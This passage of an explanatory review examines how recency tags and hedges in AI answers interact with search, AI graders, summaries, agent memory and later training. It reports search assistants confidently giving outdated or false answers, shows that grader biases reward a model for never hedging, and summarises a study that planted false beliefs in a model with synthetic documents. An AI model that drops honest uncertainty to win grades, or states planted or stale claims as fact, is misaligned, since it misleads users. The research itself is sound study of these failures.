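Researchers could test this by showing different groups the same answers about office-holders with no tag, with "I'm not sure, but", with a date, or with a date and a reason to check. They should measure agreement separately for facts that have changed and facts that haven't, and most of the facts should still be true, as in ordinary use. Participants should also say who they think holds the office today, because a reader can accept that Francis was Pope in mid-2024 without believing that he still is, and measuring only agreement with the AI would confuse the two.

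## How search tools, AI graders and later texts use the tags

A reader who sees "as of mid-2024" beside the Pope's name has to check whether a new Pope has been elected since. A program with web access can check and return the current name, which helps the reader more than any tag. Tags are still useful, because something has to trigger the search and some searches are inconclusive. Other programs also process the tagged text, including AI graders and models later trained on it, and they often penalise the tags or lose them.

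### What search fixes and what it leaves open

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without search on questions, half of which were unanswerable. With search, the models could query an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times per question. Search raised their average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%.

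The unanswerable half includes questions such as who won the 2030 World Cup. The right response to these is to abstain, which the study defines broadly enough to include some replies that only express doubt. With search, the average rate of correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models abstained correctly about 2.5 points less often on average and gained almost 13 points on the answerable questions, so search was clearly worth having, although it didn't help them recognise questions that no search could answer.

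Search also doubled the computation needed per correct response. When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while its rate of correct abstention kept falling.

Whether a search is worthwhile depends on how likely the recalled answer is to be wrong. Let *p* be that chance, *s* the chance that a search corrects a wrong answer, *e* the chance that it spoils a right one, and *k* the cost of searching as a fraction of the cost of a wrong answer. Searching pays if

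*ps* − (1 − *p*)*e* > *k*, which means if *p* > (*k* + *e*) / (*s* + *e*).

Suppose a search corrects 80% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones, and is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than *k* = 2 percentage points. A search is then worthwhile when the recalled answer has more than a 6% chance of being wrong. If facts change at a constant rate and the model had them right to begin with, its answer about who holds an office passes that threshold three months after its good coverage ends, if people hold the office for four years on average. An answer about a fact that lasts 20 years on average passes it after 15 months. For a fact that almost never changes, such as the capital of France, a search would do slightly more harm than good.

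A recency tag that gives the risk of change can therefore serve as a search trigger. Elbadry and colleagues suggest using their drift probe this way but give no figures. For the four-year office after 18 months, searching would cut the chance of a wrong answer from 31% to about 8%. After the search, a tag would have to cover the remaining errors.

### A question that doesn't mention time

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, call a question evergreen if its answer stays the same and mutable if the answer changes. Linguists labelled several thousand questions, mostly from users of a chat assistant, and the team trained a small classifier, EG-E5, to predict the label from the question alone.

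They put 400 questions, half of them mutable, to GPT-4o through its website and recorded whether it searched. The linguists' labels and the classifier's predictions both matched its searches fairly well, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.77. No measure of model uncertainty had a correlation above 0.36, but those measures came from other, openly available models, and GPT-4o's own uncertainty might have matched its searches better. If GPT-4o searched for half of the questions, a correlation of 0.77 still means that about one decision in nine was a mismatch.

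The hardest questions give no hint that time matters. EG-E5 wrongly classed "How many works has Stephen King written?" as evergreen, although the total can rise for as long as King is writing. In an assistant that searched only when a question looked mutable or the model seemed unsure, the error would play out like this:

1. The classifier reads the question, which contains no year and no word such as "current" or "latest", and labels it evergreen.
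2. The software checks the model's confidence. If the training text repeated one total many times, the model gives that total with high confidence.
3. With no sign of change and no sign of doubt, the software does not search.
4. The model states the old total without a date, and the answer leaves out anything King has published since.

A correct label at the first step would have led to a search for a recent bibliography, and the answer could have included the bibliography's date. The same signal controls both the search and the tag, so missing it removes both protections.

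The classifier would have needed to know that King was alive. Pletenev and colleagues point out that questions about a person become evergreen once the person has died, and the person may have died after the training data ended. A cautious rule could treat every count of a living person's works as mutable, but a long list of such rules would trigger many needless searches. EG-E5 already mistakes evergreen questions for mutable ones twice as often as it makes the opposite mistake. For example, it classes the area of Liechtenstein as something that changes.

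The label is also a poor guide to which answers are wrong. On six older sets of questions, it separated Llama 3.1 8B's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.47 to 0.52). Adding it to measures of uncertainty changed the best score on each set by between −0.02 and +0.03. Pletenev and colleagues count 16 of 18 comparisons in favour of using the label, but many of the differences are similarly small. The test was also hard for a time signal, because only about a tenth of the questions were mutable and the answer keys dated from 2022 or earlier. One key still lists Nigeria as Africa's largest economy, but in 2025 it was South Africa.

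### Outdated answers from assistants that search

An assistant can search the web and still give an outdated answer. In a 2025 study by public broadcasters, the four assistants tested usually cited web pages when answering questions about the news. According to the European Broadcasting Union, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 31% had serious problems with their sources. The broadcasters list outdated information among the most common factual errors but don't give a separate rate for it.

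Search tools sometimes relied on old pages. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Microsoft's Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", relying on a BBC article from 2006. When Italy's Rai asked what NATO does, Copilot used a video from 2022 and an article from 2014.

In other cases the assistant had the right information but misused it. Copilot named Francis as the current Pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. In May 2025, Gemini wrote about Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility while citing a White House page that had the correct information.

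Gemini also produced a false denial when the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked it why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. It replied that none had been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in a smaller BBC study six months earlier. The broadcasters also cite NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that the share of questions chatbots didn't answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as the chatbots adopted live web search. That fits the drop in abstention that Xie and colleagues measured, though developers changed much else about their products in the same year.

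All of these assistants now have newer versions, and in the BBC's comparison the share of answers with significant accuracy problems had already fallen from 31% to 25%. The old pages and the misread pages are still useful examples because they call for different tags.

### Tags taken from document dates

A retrieved page usually has a date, so software can write a recency tag without relying on the model's judgment. The software would copy the page's date and address into the tag. Copilot's claim about the vaccine trial would then have appeared with "source: BBC, 2006" beside it, and few readers would have mistaken the trial for recent news.

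Models tend to follow whatever text they receive. Pletenev and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the passage that came with each question in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Its accuracy on questions whose answers can change over time rose from 34% to 64%. But the passages came from the same old dataset as the answer key, so when an answer had since changed, the model was marked correct for repeating outdated text. Search results that include old pages could also lead a model to give outdated answers.

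A date tag can also make an error look more reliable. Copilot said Francis was still Pope and cited a Wikipedia page that already reported his death. Tagging the claim with the page's date would have produced "Francis is Pope, as of May 2025", which is worse than no tag because it puts a recent date on a false statement. Software would also need to check that the page supports the claim, which is much harder than reading a date.

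A page updated yesterday may repeat a figure from 2019, and the date a search engine last visited the page is little help in determining when the page was updated or how old the figure is. The most useful tag would give the date to which the fact applies and, separately, the date of the page.

Most of these uses have only been proposed. *System for Epistemologically-Informed Text Generation with Language Models*, a short technical disclosure, proposes feeding each document's authority, date and supporting evidence into the model so that its hedges match the quality of its sources. Its abstract reports no test. Cochinescu tested his source tags only on a small model, and they contain no dates. Published tests of tags taken from document dates are hard to find.

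A search that finds nothing also needs a tag, because the models in HALLMARK often took one failed look-up as proof that a paper was fake. A tag such as "No match in two catalogues, searched on October 7" would record the result without claiming that the paper is fake.

### How a phrase in the prompt changes the next answer

Assistants increasingly pass text to other models, or back to themselves, so a tag in one answer becomes part of the next prompt. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) showed early on, in *Navigating the Grey Area*, that expressions of certainty or doubt in a prompt can affect a model's accuracy. They began the model's answers to trivia questions with one of 50 phrases, such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", and had the model complete them.

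GPT-3, a model from 2020, was less accurate after openings that expressed certainty (40% correct over four sets of questions) than after openings that expressed doubt (47%). On one set, accuracy was 42% with "I'm certain it's" and 56% with "I would need to double check but maybe it's". The extreme case was a set of 53 questions about capital cities, where accuracy was 14% with "We realize it's" and 100% with many other phrases.

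The researchers think this happens because the model imitates how people write. Someone who replies to a question with "maybe it's" is often about to give the answer. In a popular collection of training text, phrases of doubt were more common in the answers on question-and-answer websites, and phrases of certainty were more common in the questions.

Newer models were less sensitive to the phrasing. On the trivia set, the accuracy gap between hedged and emphatic openings was about eight points for GPT-3 and three for GPT-4, and models have changed a great deal since. The phrases also opened the model's own answer, whereas a tag in a retrieved document marks someone else's claim. The effect of tags is therefore probably a different size, but a developer who adds them to text that another model will read should check that model's accuracy with and without them.

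### AI graders that mark down hedged answers

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, both in tests and in training. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), which appeared at the NAACL conference in 2025, tested whether a hedge changes the grade. Its researchers took 2,000 answers by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o then rewrote each one with a phrase of certainty or of doubt, and people checked that the result read naturally. The graders also received a reference answer, so they didn't have to know the facts themselves. These are the results for GPT-4's answers:

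| Grader | Right answers accepted, no hedge | Right answers accepted, hedged | Wrong answers rejected, no hedge | Wrong answers rejected, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

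Four of the five graders rejected more answers when they contained a hedge, whether the answer was right or wrong. GPT-4 Turbo rejected slightly fewer. Within the Llama family, hedges affected larger models less. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for Bing's right answers fell less, but it still dropped from 88.9% to 82.3% when the answers were hedged. People doing the same task on a sample of 100 answers judged correctly 87.3% of the time without hedges and 87.0% with them.

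Some of the hedges were strong, and a grader might reasonably read "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" as a refusal. Most graders also showed a bias against hedging when they chose between two answers. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers without changing their content, that fell to 22.8%.

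GPT-4o's figures show what a model would learn from such a grader. Suppose an answer has a chance *q* of being right and earns one point if the grader accepts it. Without a hedge it earns 0.927*q* + 0.179(1 − *q*) on average, and with one it earns 0.737*q* + 0.114(1 − *q*). The hedge therefore costs

0.065 + 0.125*q*.

This is positive for every value of *q*, so the model scores best by never hedging, even when it is almost certainly wrong. With a fixed bonus of 0.10 for hedging, the model would score better by hedging only when its answer had less than a 28% chance of being right. A developer would have to recalculate the bonus for every grader.

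Structured labels are simpler to handle than hedges inside a sentence, because software could remove the label before the grader sees the answer and score the label separately with a rule such as the squared-error reward. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports that with better prompts, graders marked down phrases of doubt less, but still did so. The study did not cover dates, so it is unclear whether graders also mark down "as of mid-2024".

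### Tags lost in summaries and stored notes

A summary has to leave something out, and qualifications are easy to cut. Shortening "As of mid-2024, Francis was Pope" to "Francis is Pope" turns a true statement into a false one.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examines the same sort of change in summaries of scientific papers. It treats past-tense results as narrower than present-tense ones, because "the drug reduced pain" describes one group of patients and "the drug reduces pain" describes patients in general. The study counts a summary as overgeneralised if it contains a general conclusion that the original lacks. A summary that drops a recency tag also overgeneralises, by extending a claim about one period to later ones.

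AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps, risk losing tags each time they rewrite their notes. An agent may save a claim, condense its notes when they grow long, and read them again weeks later. If each rewriting keeps 90% of the tags, about 59% remain after five rewritings. The 90% is an assumption, since direct measurements of tags in agents' memories are scarce. Words such as "currently" or "last month" can become misleading even if every rewriting keeps them, because the notes may no longer include the date they refer to.

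A stored probability goes out of date, just as the confidence a model learned in training does. It is safer to store the date and the kind of fact in separate fields, which software copies unchanged, and to recalculate the probability at each reading.

### Training on text labelled false

Text that models write ends up on the web and in later training data, so a tag could in principle warn the next model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how well a much blunter warning works in *Believe It or Not*, a study of how deeply a model accepts false facts that researchers plant in it. For each fact, they wrote about 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them together with ordinary web text.

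In one version, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another, the notice also listed the document's false statements. Both notices weakened the model's belief in absurd claims, such as a wrong law of gravity. They made little or no difference to its belief in plausible ones, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.

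When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it used the warning to identify them as false. But training on the text still led it to state the claim as fact later, without the warning.

Training the model on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true did work. When the researchers then removed the instruction, the model no longer held the beliefs. Slocum and colleagues think the model learned the claims as part of a role. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents.

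Some of the planted facts concerned events after the model's cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Before training, the model declined about half of the open questions about such events because they came after its cutoff. After training on documents without warnings, it declined only 20%. A model that learns a false claim can therefore also lose some of its caution about events after its cutoff.

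Forty thousand documents about one claim is far more repetition than most errors on the web get, and the notices marked the text as false rather than uncertain or old. A model may also retain a date more easily than a warning. The model that Dhingra and colleagues trained with dates learned to connect facts with years, but its test questions also included a year, while Slocum and colleagues asked their questions without the notice. A model may keep the link between a label and a claim but use it only when the label appears again in the prompt. That would be of little help to a user who simply asks who the Pope is.
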